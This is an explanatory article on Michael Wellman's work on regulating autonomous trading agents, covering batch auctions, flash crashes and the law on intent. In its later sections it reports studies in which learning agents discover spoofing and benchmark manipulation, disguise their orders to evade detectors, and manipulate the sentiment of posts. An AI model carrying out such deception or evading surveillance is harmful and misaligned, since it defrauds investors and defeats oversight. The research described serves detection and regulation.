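# Michael Wellman on regulating autonomous AI agents in markets and society

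## Trading algorithms and the case for changing market rules, from 2009

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies how AI programs behave in markets. Since 2009 he has also argued publicly about how regulators should treat these programs. He earned a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988, worked as a researcher in the US Air Force, and joined Michigan in 1992, where he studied auctions and electronic commerce. In *AI in Financial Markets*, an interview with the finance-software company Hyperbots, he recalled that his group "purposefully avoided" finance for years because the field was secretive and its members had no ambition to beat the market. Around 2009, when flash trading (exchanges showing some orders to selected traders a fraction of a second early) made the news, he decided that computer scientists should help explain what algorithms were doing to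 markets. He has since served on advisory committees for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which monitors financial stability, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

### Markets without people in the loop

Most stock exchanges run a continuous double auction. Traders send in limit orders, each stating the highest price they will pay or the lowest they will accept. The exchange's computer keeps unmatched orders in an order book. The highest buying price in the book is the bid, the lowest selling price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. When a new order meets the price of one already waiting, the two trade at once at the waiting order's price.

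Algorithmic trading means buying and selling in such a market by computer program. The program need not contain any AI, as Wellman noted in his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023), although developers often use the latest AI techniques. Many of these programs are autonomous agents, which make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. They work this way mainly because a program that reacts to news in a millisecond would lose its advantage if it had to wait for approval. Trading was also easy to automate, because a program only has to choose which orders to send, at what price and when.

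Wellman concludes from this that algorithmic trading was the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes and economically significant field. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because trading firms guard their methods, and he concedes that nobody can tell from public information how much AI their programs contain. The weaker claim that trading firms let software act alone with large sums long before chatbots existed does not depend on how much AI the software contained.

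### Latency arbitrage

Latency is the time a trader needs to receive information and act on it. Latency arbitrage is profiting from price differences between markets by reacting milliseconds or microseconds sooner than others. The opportunity arises in American stocks because the same share trades on many exchanges. A central processor collects the best prices from all of them and publishes a single national quote, which brokers use to decide where to send an order. The quote arrives milliseconds late, so a firm that takes data directly from each exchange can work out the new quote before the public sees it.

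Wah and Wellman (2013), in *Latency Arbitrage, Market Fragmentation, and Efficiency*, gave an example with one security and two exchanges:

1. The national quote shows a best bid of 104 and a best ask of 110.
2. A seller offers one share at 105 on exchange 1. Nobody is bidding that much, so the order waits.
3. Before the national quote updates, a buyer arrives who will pay up to 109. The quote still shows 110 as the lowest ask, so the broker sees no trade to be had elsewhere and leaves the order on the buyer's usual venue, exchange 2.
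4. A fast trader sees both books, buys at 105 on exchange 1, sells at 109 on exchange 2, and keeps 4.

With an up-to-date quote, the buyer's order would have gone to exchange 1 and traded at 105. The fast trader has taken a profit of 4 from a trade that would have happened anyway. An even faster trader can take that profit from the first, so firms keep spending on cables, microwave links and space next to the exchanges' servers. Wah estimated the potential profit from this kind of arbitrage across US exchanges at more than $3 billion in 2014.

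A related race takes place within a single exchange. When news makes a standing quote out of date, the trader who posted it rushes to cancel it while others rush to trade against it. If N equally fast traders react, the one who posted the quote loses (N − 1)/N of the time, so traders who post quotes protect themselves by quoting wider spreads to everyone. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites measurements of these races in the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies, where they make up roughly 20% of trading volume and cost about half a basis point (0.005%), a third of the spread that investors effectively pay.

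### What clearing at intervals changes

Wellman's remedy is the frequent batch auction, which he has usually called a frequent call market. The exchange collects orders for a short fixed interval and keeps them hidden. When the interval ends, it finds the single price at which supply and demand balance and executes every matching order at that price. Unmatched orders carry over to the next round.

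Suppose the two orders in the example reach one such market within the same interval. When the market clears, the seller at 105 and the buyer at 109 trade at 107 under the midpoint rule of the 2013 model, leaving the fast trader no gap to exploit. Speed still has a little value, since news can break just before the market clears. But if the market clears every half-second, a trader with a one-millisecond lead can use it only when news falls within one particular millisecond out of 500, and must then compete on price with other fast traders.

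Batching has a second benefit, which would remain even if all traders were equally fast. Continuous markets match traders as they arrive. Suppose two buyers value a share at 110 and 104, and two sellers value it at 107 and 100. If the 110 buyer and the 107 seller arrive first, they trade for a gain of 3, and the other two then trade for a gain of 4, making a total of 7. If the market had waited for all four, it would have matched the 110 buyer with the 100 seller for a gain of 10. The other two would not have traded, because the remaining seller values the share more than the remaining buyer does. In a continuous market, only a third of the possible arrival orders lead to this best outcome. Economists call the sum of such gains total surplus, and it is the main measure in Wellman's studies.

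### From a blog entry to the Senate

Wellman made the proposal in a blog entry of 30 July 2009, "Countering High-Frequency Trading", and cited it again in his 2016 slides for *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, under the heading of one-second call markets. The blog Messy Matters took up the idea at the time, arguing that the race consumed billions in talent and equipment and that a small change to the matching rule would remove most of the incentive. The best-known academic case came in a July 2013 draft by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim.

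In December 2013 Wellman and his co-authors, including the finance scholar Uday Rajan, wrote to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American futures markets (Wah, Barr and colleagues, 2013). They endorsed frequent call markets and suggested clearing every second, but their requests were modest. They asked regulators to confirm that hiding orders between clearings would not break disclosure rules, to let brokers route orders to such markets, and to hold exchanges accountable for keeping the orders secret. They made no firm recommendation on whether to require or subsidise the change because they lacked information on costs and benefits.

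Ten years later, speaking for himself before the Senate Banking Committee, Wellman listed the proposal among those he and others had advocated, this time using half a second as the example interval. Any interval works if it is far longer than the gap between fast and slow traders, and a shorter one makes investors wait less.

### What the simulations found

Market data cannot show how the same traders would have fared under different rules, so Wellman's group uses agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many traders interact under set rules. The 2013 model has 250 investors, two exchanges, a delayed national quote and one infinitely fast arbitrageur. The investors are deliberately simple. Each has a private value for the security and asks for a random margin on top. Wah and Wellman ran 200 simulations of 15 seconds each at every delay setting from zero to one second, using the same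 stream of investors for each market design.

The arbitrageur took more from investors than it earned, so total surplus fell even with its profits counted. Spreads widened, and trades went through at most 30 milliseconds faster. A single batch market did much better, even though the modellers had made the test harder for it by assuming that a trade loses about 45% of its value to an investor for each second of delay. Under that assumption, batching was clearly better at intervals from 100 to 900 milliseconds, but its advantage disappeared at one second. The letter to the Commission, which attached the paper, made the somewhat stronger claim that one-second clearing raised surplus even under steep discounting.

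Wah and Wellman chose settings that would generate plenty of arbitrage, so the direction of the results is stronger evidence than their size. The fixed, simple strategies were another weakness. In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, Wah and Wellman (2016) therefore let simulated investors choose among strategies and looked for equilibria, combinations in which no trader gains by switching. The main conclusions held in most of the settings they tried.

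The same methods produced more favorable results for market makers. A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. In *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) compared 30 simulated environments with and without one. Total surplus rose in all but four of the comparisons, but investors did not always benefit. A single market maker was more likely to help them in thin markets, where few people trade and a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. In thick markets, its profits could exceed the surplus it added, leaving investors worse off, as Wellman told the Senate. With two or four competing market makers, spreads narrowed and investors did better in every environment than with one or none.

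Wellman's general advice to regulators draws on these two lines of work. He told the senators that his research aims to separate the practices and circumstances that help from those that hurt, rather than to judge algorithmic trading as a whole, and to find market designs that encourage the first and deter the second. Batching fits this advice well because, according to the 2013 letter, it would still attract fast market makers while shutting out traders who prey on slow quotes. The approach requires regulators to know which practices are in use, but trading firms are secretive, and Wellman counts that secrecy as a source of risk.

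### The price of waiting

The main objection to batching is that no trades can happen between clears, which interrupts price discovery, the process by which trades bring new information into prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that batching as a general replacement for continuous trading replaces one problem, the speed race, with another, stale prices. Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu support part of this in *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*. In their model, the best trading frequency matches the news schedule when news is scheduled, but can be far higher than the rate at which news arrives when it comes at random. They also find that slow traders tend to prefer less frequent trading than fast ones do.

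Batching also has a drawback in Wellman's own model. Prices in the batch market strayed further from the security's underlying value than in any other design, while the arbitrageur's activity pulled prices closer to it. His side argued in the 2013 letter that some range of batch intervals is long enough to end the race and short enough to keep prices timely. Jagannathan (2022) gives this some support. When a given sequence of orders from a continuous market was matched in one-second batches, the trades and prices were nearly the same. However, that exercise holds traders' behaviour fixed, and the reform is meant to change it.

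The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange used batch auctions for years. It shortened the interval between auctions from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones to account for the pandemic, which was breaking out at the same time. Losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4%, and the spread that investors effectively paid rose by 5.1%. Measures of price efficiency were mixed, so they do not clearly support the claim that continuous trading prices shares better.

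Other studies of the same switch favour continuous trading. Aldridge cites Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), who found that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies and that efficiency barely changed for large ones, although faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Citadel Securities, a large market maker with a stake in the answer, reported in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads fell. Indriawan and colleagues, using their Korean comparison, instead found slightly fewer shares on offer and wider spreads. Together, the studies suggest that the case for batching is strongest in large, heavily traded stocks, where traders compete most on speed, and weak in small ones. None of them tests Wellman's proposal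 directly, since Taiwan's interval was ten times as long as his half-second.

Europe has shorter auctions, but they run beside continuous markets. Aldridge reports a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority in which 99.9% of orders in these auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere. An auction that takes its price from a continuous market gives no evidence of how well batching would discover prices alone. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that European trading shifted away from open continuous markets between 2022 and 2025, partly towards frequent batch auctions. In the United States, the exchange operator Cboe won approval in 2021 to add batch auctions to one of its smaller exchanges, and planned to keep continuous trading there.

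Exchanges have little reason to go further on their own, because they sell fast connections and data and earn more when volume is higher. After Taiwan's switch, the exchange used its newsletter, The Taiwan Monthly, to celebrate a rise of more than 80% in the value of shares traded. Indriawan and colleagues also found higher volume and thought latency arbitrage was the likely cause.

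## Trading agents as a test case for regulating AI, 2015 to 2018

Wellman's case for batch auctions concerned one rule in one kind of market. In 2015 he began to treat it as part of the wider problem of how to write rules for any economy in which AI programs make the decisions. In the Science article *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI research as an attempt to build *machina economicus*, a machine version of the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They then asked what rules should govern how such machines deal with each other if the attempt succeeds or comes close.

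Economists already know how to design rules under which self-interested people produce a good result, but many of these designs assume that everyone finds their best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, because the bid affects only who wins, not what the winner pays. People can easily miss this strategy, but a well-built program would find it. Parkes and Wellman therefore suggested that such theories may suit artificial agents better than people. The frequent batch auction likewise leaves traders' motives alone and changes only which strategies are profitable. But agents that reliably find the best strategy will also find harmful ones that badly designed rules make profitable.

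### A grant to study AI threats to finance

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, backed Wellman's next project, "Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System", with a recommended grant of $200,000. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project paid for the grant programme. The project's summary, which the institute printed with a profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, begins with the 2008 financial crisis. A financial crisis is a shock to beliefs about what assets are worth and who can pay their debts, and it puts people out of work even though it destroys no factories.

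Wellman planned to build a general model of an automated trader and use simulations to search for weaknesses that such traders could exploit. He also planned to model the network of debts between financial institutions to learn how an unusual price in one market could lead to a panic elsewhere. His earlier simulations measured who gained and lost within a market but did not track how damage spread beyond it. The results were meant to inform market rules, monitoring tools and regulation.

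The project also brought him new audiences. In June 2016 he spoke at a colloquium of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. That August he wrote an article for general readers in The Conversation; the Center on Finance, Law and Policy's *Is the regime of algorithmic traders making the financial world more dangerous?* (2016) summarises it. In December 2018 he gave an invited talk, *When Algorithms Trade* (2018), to machine-learning researchers at the NeurIPS conference.

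### Why trading agents are hard to control

According to Kumar, Wellman gave four reasons. Trading agents act faster than any person can intervene. A firm can copy one method across many securities and exchanges, so a single mistake can occur in all of them at once. The agents act independently, even in circumstances their programmers did not foresee. They also adapt, so an agent's behaviour may change after it has passed its tests. In his June slides, Wellman listed only three special traits and counted learning as part of autonomy.

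The profile's example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), which oversees American stock markets, traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order-routing program. The move broke a function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in the program. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened, some customer orders set off the broken function, which could not detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. The router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and, according to the SEC, lost more than $460 million. Kumar gives the loss as $440 million, nearly four times the firm's profit in 2011.

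Kumar attributes the disaster to one line of code, but the SEC put more weight on missing safeguards. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and its staff did not act on 97 automated emails, sent before trading began, that mentioned the error. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

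Knight is a good example of speed and independent action but not of adaptation, because the router did not learn and only followed faulty instructions. That also made the case legally easy. The rule placed a duty on the firm, so the SEC never had to determine the program's objective.

Wellman doubted that regulators could keep up with more capable systems. He told Kumar that agencies such as the SEC were "really outgunned as far as the technology goes" and lacked the expertise or infrastructure to follow the industry. The Knight case partly supports this view, since the penalty came 14 months after the event and was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Wellman thought academics could help by inferring from the outside what trading programs must be doing.

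### Four levels of an arbitrage bot

In the June 2016 talk Wellman described a general trading program called Arb-Bot. It would look for any difference in price between markets for the same asset, whether or not exploiting it took unusual speed. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same asset. A security that tracks an index should cost about as much as the shares in that index, so a gap between the two is also an opportunity. Wellman ranked the bot's possible actions from least to most aggressive. Existing rules and his own proposals suggest what a regulator could do at each level, though he did not match the levels with remedies himself.

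At the first level, the bot passively searches for price gaps and trades on them. This is ordinary business and usually brings prices back into line, so a regulator has little reason to stop it. Safeguards like those Knight lacked would limit accidents, and batch auctions would remove the reward for pure speed.

A bot at the second level moves prices itself to widen the gaps. The standard method is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Wellman showed a record from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of how a trader named Coscia did it:

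1. Coscia's program bid for 17 lots (a lot is a fixed contract size) at 115.86.
2. It then offered 261 lots for sale at slightly higher prices, which made supply look heavy.
3. Within a quarter of a second other traders had sold him his 17 lots, and the program cancelled all the large offers about 30 milliseconds later.
4. It repeated the trick in reverse, with 309 lots of false buying interest, and sold the 17 lots at 115.88.

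The whole cycle took 0.609 seconds. A regulator with complete order records can search for this pattern, because the records include cancelled orders. Proving an offence is harder, because American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. Wellman left open whether software could learn such strategies by itself, and his group had already begun to study spoofing in simulated markets.

At the third level, the bot creates new opportunities, either by inventing financial instruments or by deliberately splitting trade in an asset across more venues so that its prices diverge. Regulators could require a named firm to take responsibility for every new product or venue when it enters the market. But banks and exchanges also lawfully invent instruments and split trade across venues, and a confusing product may be a fraud or merely a bad idea.

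The fourth level is malicious subversion of markets. Kumar's example is an AI that hacks accounts to report false events and then profits when prices move. The law already forbids people to do this, so the problem is enforcement. A market regulator can halt trading to limit the damage, but stopping the hack is a job for computer security and the police.

Wellman himself proposed an early warning system of public Arb-Bots, which would search for arbitrage opportunities but never trade, to show what private bots might be finding. These public bots could use the written terms of each security to look for combinations that must pay the same but have different prices, or use machine learning to discover such relationships.

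The plan is attractive because it needs no access to any firm's secret code. It suits the first level best. A public bot that finds a gap between two prices cannot determine whether the gap arose naturally or because someone spoofed the market, unless it also has data on who placed and cancelled which orders. Published alerts would also let every other trader see where to profit. That may be welcome for a simple price gap, which would close sooner, but it could make matters worse for a weakness that invites manipulation.

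### Boundaries and the capacity to enforce them

Wellman and Uday Rajan turned these ideas into an ethical and legal argument in "Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents". It began as a discussion paper at a July 2016 workshop (programme in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*) and was published in the journal Minds and Machines in 2017. They argued that algorithmic trading has been successful and has spread faster than anyone's understanding of its effects. As agents become more competent, they will be able to make broader choices that programmers used to make for them. Society therefore needs to decide which of these choices are acceptable, develop norms to match, and give enforcers the means to apply them. They presented trading both as a problem in its own right and as a case study for regulating autonomous agents in general.

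Competent trading agents make it unclear what counts as manipulation because the definition depends on intention. The SEC defines manipulation as intentional conduct designed to deceive investors, and regulators already struggle to distinguish it from legitimate innovation when the trader is a person. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the journal issue by Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, asked what would count as intentional in a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict.

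The philosopher John Danaher interviewed Wellman and Rajan in May 2017 for *Episode #22* of Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). They discussed the social benefits of trading agents before the dangers. They then built the case from the example of an agent that performs arbitrage on index securities, and moved from there to spoofing and other manipulation. Starting with an agent whose goal is lawful and useful is a sensible way to defend the argument, because it leads to the question of what else might serve that goal. They spent less than four minutes on remedies and about eleven on manipulation, and closed with lessons for the AI control problem, the problem of keeping capable AI systems within limits that people set.

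In another article in the same issue of the journal, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio challenged the emphasis on autonomy. According to Boddington and colleagues' summary, they argued that the word leads people to imagine machines with human-like independence and to overlook the humans who design, deploy and maintain them. The Knight case fits their view well, since people left the old code in place and did not act on the emails. Their objection is weaker when an agent finds a manipulative strategy nobody taught it. People still chose to deploy the agent, but that choice alone would not show that they meant to deceive anyone.

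### Who or what causes ultrafast crashes

Bots can also do harm without breaking any rules. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 900 points in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen. Official investigators blamed the crash on a mutual fund's program that sold $4.1 billion of futures, and found that high-frequency traders worsened the fall but did not start it. The data firm Nanex disputed this and pointed to floods of quotes and delays in the exchanges' data.

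In his talk, Wellman asked why the crash had happened, then described two rival explanations for much smaller events of the same kind, called ultrafast extreme events or mini flash crashes. These usually affect a single stock. Under Nanex's definition, the price must move at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten steps in the same direction.

Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 ultrafast crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, about 15 per trading day. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they argued that markets had shifted abruptly from mixed human and machine trading to an all-machine phase in which crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds are frequent. People cannot react that fast, so Johnson's group looked for the cause in how many algorithms interact.

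Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed such crashes on an American trading rule and an order type, the intermarket sweep order. The rule forbids an exchange to trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it protects only the best price in each exchange's order book. A trader using a sweep order sends orders to take the best price on every exchange and, at the same moment, sends a large order to one of them. The large order can then trade at progressively worse prices on that exchange, even while the next-best prices on other exchanges are better. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were sweep orders.

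Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and found that sweep orders started 67.85% of them. Automatic routing between exchanges started another 4.64%, and the rest fitted neither pattern. The researchers thought high-frequency traders probably sent the sweep orders, but they blamed the rules and asked regulators to consider banning such orders.

A later test favours Golub's side. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied 5,529 events in large American stocks during 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward spikes, a single order, which a human trader could also have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5%. But their data recorded time only to the second and came from years of financial crisis. The events have continued since the crisis, at about a dozen a day according to *The October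 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the analysis to 2014 and 2021, still describes their mechanisms as controversial.

The dispute matters for regulation because the two explanations call for different remedies. If a sweep order causes a crash, a regulator can change one rule and identify the firm that sent the order. If the crash comes from many algorithms reacting to each other, checking them one at a time would miss the danger, and each firm may have tested its own program properly. On present evidence, the order type explains more of the small events, but it does not explain the Flash Crash.

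### From trading bots to superintelligence

Wellman told Kumar that experience with near-term AI was one way to prepare for "the far-out AI". He hoped that lessons from regulating today's agents would still apply "when the superintelligence comes along", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence in all areas. He did not promise complete reliability, even for trading.

Wellman's account of the problem applies outside finance better than his remedies do. Speed, easy copying, secretive developers and laws written around human intention are found in other fields too. Newer work also supports his worry that programs could learn misconduct by themselves. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports simulations in which autonomous trading algorithms found ways to collude and to manipulate prices. Wellman's four levels leave out collusion because they describe one bot at a time,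 whereas Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat it as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI agents can fail.

The remedies depend on features of exchanges that other fields lack. Every order passes through the exchange's computers, where a regulator can change the matching rule, limit price moves or halt trading. Some mistakes can also be reversed, and exchanges cancelled some trades after the Flash Crash. An AI that writes software, sends messages and moves money has no comparable single point where a regulator could intervene. Boddington and colleagues raised a different doubt, that Wellman and Rajan had taken the existing financial system and its values for granted, while general conclusions about AI would also require examining the ethical framework.

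Wellman's own levels show the limits of comparing trading agents with superintelligent AI. Passive arbitrage and spoofing take place inside a market that regulators already watch, and most practical experience comes from such cases. A superintelligent system would be most dangerous at the fourth level, where it could act outside the market and trading rules would no longer apply to it.

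## Manipulation that an algorithm learns by itself, and who answers for it

In his June 2016 slides, Wellman listed three open questions about manipulation: whether a program can learn it automatically, whether anyone can reliably detect it in market data, and whether researchers can build trading agents that spoofing does not fool. His group later worked on all three. On the first, it found that a program can learn to manipulate when its only instruction is to make money. That finding led to his main legal argument, which he presented to the Senate in 2023.

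### Spoofing a simulated market

Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book. In the model that Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built to study it, 28 or 65 ordinary traders could therefore choose between two kinds of strategy. One ignores the book and asks for a random margin over the trader's own estimate of value. The other, heuristic belief learning, uses recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price will trade. For a sell order at price P, the estimate is a fraction:

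- The top counts past sell orders at P or higher that traded, plus buy orders at P or higher.
- The bottom is the same count plus past sell orders at P or lower that failed to trade.

The seller multiplies this chance by the profit at each price and picks the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose a seller values a share at 90. At a price of 98, the counts give a chance of 18/20, or 90%, and an expected gain of 7.2. At 100, they give 8/12, or 67%, and an expected gain of 6.7, so the seller asks 98. Now a spoofer adds eight false buy orders at 100. The chances rise to 26/28 at 98 and 16/20 at 100, so the expected gains become 7.4 and 8.0, and the seller asks 100 instead.

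The simulated spoofer arrived a tenth of the way through each session and placed a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid. The order book usually held far less, averaging 12 units on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. Whenever the best bid moved, the spoofer replaced the order. Wang and Wellman assumed that it could react instantly, so its false order never traded.

For each setting, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that differed only in whether a spoofer was present. Prices rose after the spoofer arrived, more so in the smaller market. Traders who read the order book lost more money than those who ignored it gained, so total surplus fell.

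The spoofer's own gain was modest. Wang and Wellman gave it a simple plan of buying low, waiting and selling high, which made money even without deception. Spoofing during the wait raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 (about 2%) in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 (about 9%) in the larger one. When the researchers let the ordinary traders change strategy in response, fewer of them read the order book. In most settings some still did, because the information remained worth having, so spoofing was still possible.

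### Detectors and evaders

The 2017 spoofer followed a script, which makes it easy to recognise. A manipulator using machine learning could vary its behaviour until it no longer matched that pattern. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, modelled this contest between manipulator and detector with three components. A generator rewrites a manipulator's stream of orders to make it resemble a normal trader's but keep its effect on prices. A discriminator classifies order streams as rewritten or real. A market simulator then measures how well the disguised manipulation works.

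The normal trader in the experiments was a market maker, which constantly places and cancels orders for lawful reasons. The generator produced order streams that resembled the market maker's quoting and looked quite different from the original manipulation. Wang and Wellman thought regulators could use these streams, since a detector trained on many generated examples of disguised manipulation should be harder to fool.

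Wellman told the Senate that detecting manipulation is an arms race in which the evader can immediately exploit any advance in detection. In his group's studies, evading detection also weakened the manipulation, though he could not be sure that this would always hold. A likely reason is that a spoof misleads traders by making one side of the order book look heavy, and imitating a market maker, who quotes on both sides, reduces that imbalance. If so, surveillance is useful even when it catches nobody, because it forces manipulators to use weaker methods. This benefit would probably be smaller for manipulation that relies on ordinary trades, since these need little disguise.

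### Losing on the trades and winning on the contract

Benchmark manipulation means trading to move a reference price so that other contracts tied to that price pay more. In an invented example, the benchmark is the average price of all shares traded in a session, weighted by volume. Other people trade 900 shares at $100. A trader who thinks the share is worth $100 buys another 100 at $102, losing $200 but raising the benchmark from $100 to $100.20. The trader also holds a contract that pays according to the benchmark on 5,000 shares, so the extra 20 cents per share brings in $1,000. Overall, the trader gains $800, the people who sold at $102 gain $200, and the other party to the contract loses $1,000.

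In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), Shearer, Michigan law professor Gabriel Rauterberg and Wellman studied this scheme with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The manipulator's payoff was its trading profit plus its benchmark holding, either 40 or −40 units, multiplied by the final benchmark. It could shift its order prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 for a security worth about 100,000. They simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for equilibria. In every setting they tried, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or about 2.5%.

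The gains and losses followed the pattern of the example. The manipulator lost money on its trades but made back more than that through the benchmark. The ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that were bad for itself. But the surplus from trading itself fell, because the manipulator's offers drew people into trades that otherwise made no sense. For example, a seller who values a share at $101 will sell it for $102 to a manipulator who values it at $100. The main losers were outsiders with contracts on the opposite side from the manipulator's.

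This makes the practice hard to police. The ordinary traders have no reason to complain or avoid the manipulator, and an exchange that examines only its own orders sees someone paying slightly too much. To find the motive, a regulator needs to know what contracts the trader holds elsewhere. The stakes can be large. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that banks were convicted of rigging, underpinned more than $300 trillion of loans, according to Shearer and colleagues. Because banks reported LIBOR's inputs themselves, reformers wanted benchmarks based on real transactions. The simulation shows that these can be manipulated too.

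The 2019 manipulator followed a rule that its designers had written. The later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The pattern of winners and losers was the same. At the hearing, Wellman explained that such a system tries many actions, learns which ones work, and will "naturally stumble on" manipulation as a way to profit, even if nobody instructs it to manipulate.

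The program did seek only profit, but that profit included the payoff from the benchmark. A firm could prevent this kind of manipulation by training its program on trading profit alone, excluding its contract positions. That would not prevent spoofing, which is profitable within a single market. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will discover spoofing, and found that Nasdaq's order data met them. This suggests that an algorithm could learn to spoof on a real exchange, though it does not show that any firm's algorithm has done so.

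Algorithms can also learn to manipulate through words. Wellman warned the senators that language models could spread misleading information the way people already promote worthless shares on social media. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a reinforcement-learning trader to a language model that posted to a feed other simulated traders could read. The trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

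### Whose intent

Much American manipulation law depends on intent, so a court may find nobody to blame when a program learned the conduct, even if a human trader could be convicted for the same trades. The developer may have wanted only profit, and the law has no established way to treat a program's response to rewards as a state of mind.

Wellman calls this an AI loophole, a gap that opens when a law assumes a person makes the decision and a machine makes it instead. He had been working on the legal side of the problem with Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Barr, another Michigan law professor. Their October 2021 draft was titled "The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law? An Experimental Approach with Deep Reinforcement Learning". In the Senate he spoke only for himself and asked, more cautiously, whether existing laws hold those who put AIs to work accountable.

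The Senate Banking Committee published the transcript of the 20 September 2023 hearing as *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether someone who released a profit-seeking program without wanting it to manipulate prices would be liable if it did so anyway. Wellman, citing conversations with his law school colleagues, replied that it was "at best unclear what the law would say about that". He added that even a developer who wanted to avoid manipulation would find it very hard to make sure the program never did it by accident.

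Van Hollen asked another witness, Melissa Koide of the research group FinRegLab, whether the laws needed updating. She deferred to the third witness, Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Gorfine thought firms following proper practice would identify the risk and build controls against it. He said that wilfully avoiding doing so "sounds reckless to me". He thought recklessness came very close to satisfying the intent requirement, though he had not researched the point.

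His suggestion works well for part of the law. The Commission's general anti-manipulation rule, adopted in 2011, covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, and because Wellman's experiments are public, a firm would struggle to claim that learned manipulation was unforeseeable. But under the Commission's 2013 guidance, spoofing requires more than recklessness. Gorfine's argument also doesn't cover careful firms. If a developer tests thoroughly and the program still learns to manipulate, nobody has been reckless, even though the outsiders in the benchmark example still lose money.

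Other senators doubted that AI needed special treatment. Mike Rounds said that what was illegal before AI remains illegal, and that people who abuse the technology should face prosecution. His point covers a person who deliberately uses AI to manipulate, a case where Wellman saw no gap in the law of intent. Elizabeth Warren said there is "no AI exception to our consumer protection laws", and that a lender cannot discriminate and then blame the AI.

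Warren was talking to Koide about lending. American fair-lending law can hold a lender responsible for a discriminatory outcome whether or not anyone intended it, so it makes little difference whether a person or a program made the decision. That principle does not settle cases where manipulation law requires intent. Her example is more useful as a model for reform, because it shows that a law based on outcomes has no loophole for harm that nobody intended.

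### Making the deployer responsible

When the committee's chair, Sherrod Brown, asked about banks' chatbots, Wellman said that the solution comes down to accountability, and that whoever deploys such tools should be responsible for how they behave. He did not apply this principle to trading in his answer, but he had already raised the same question of responsibility about trading programs in his testimony.

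Senator Mark Warner asked whether Congress needed a new law, higher penalties or a lower burden of proof to deal with AI manipulation, which he compared to chemical weapons because they carry sanctions beyond those for ordinary arms. Wellman agreed that AI could "supercharge" manipulation and might evade the current rules, but he did not choose among Warner's options. He said the money stolen in a single case matters less than the danger that investors will stop trusting the market and leave it.

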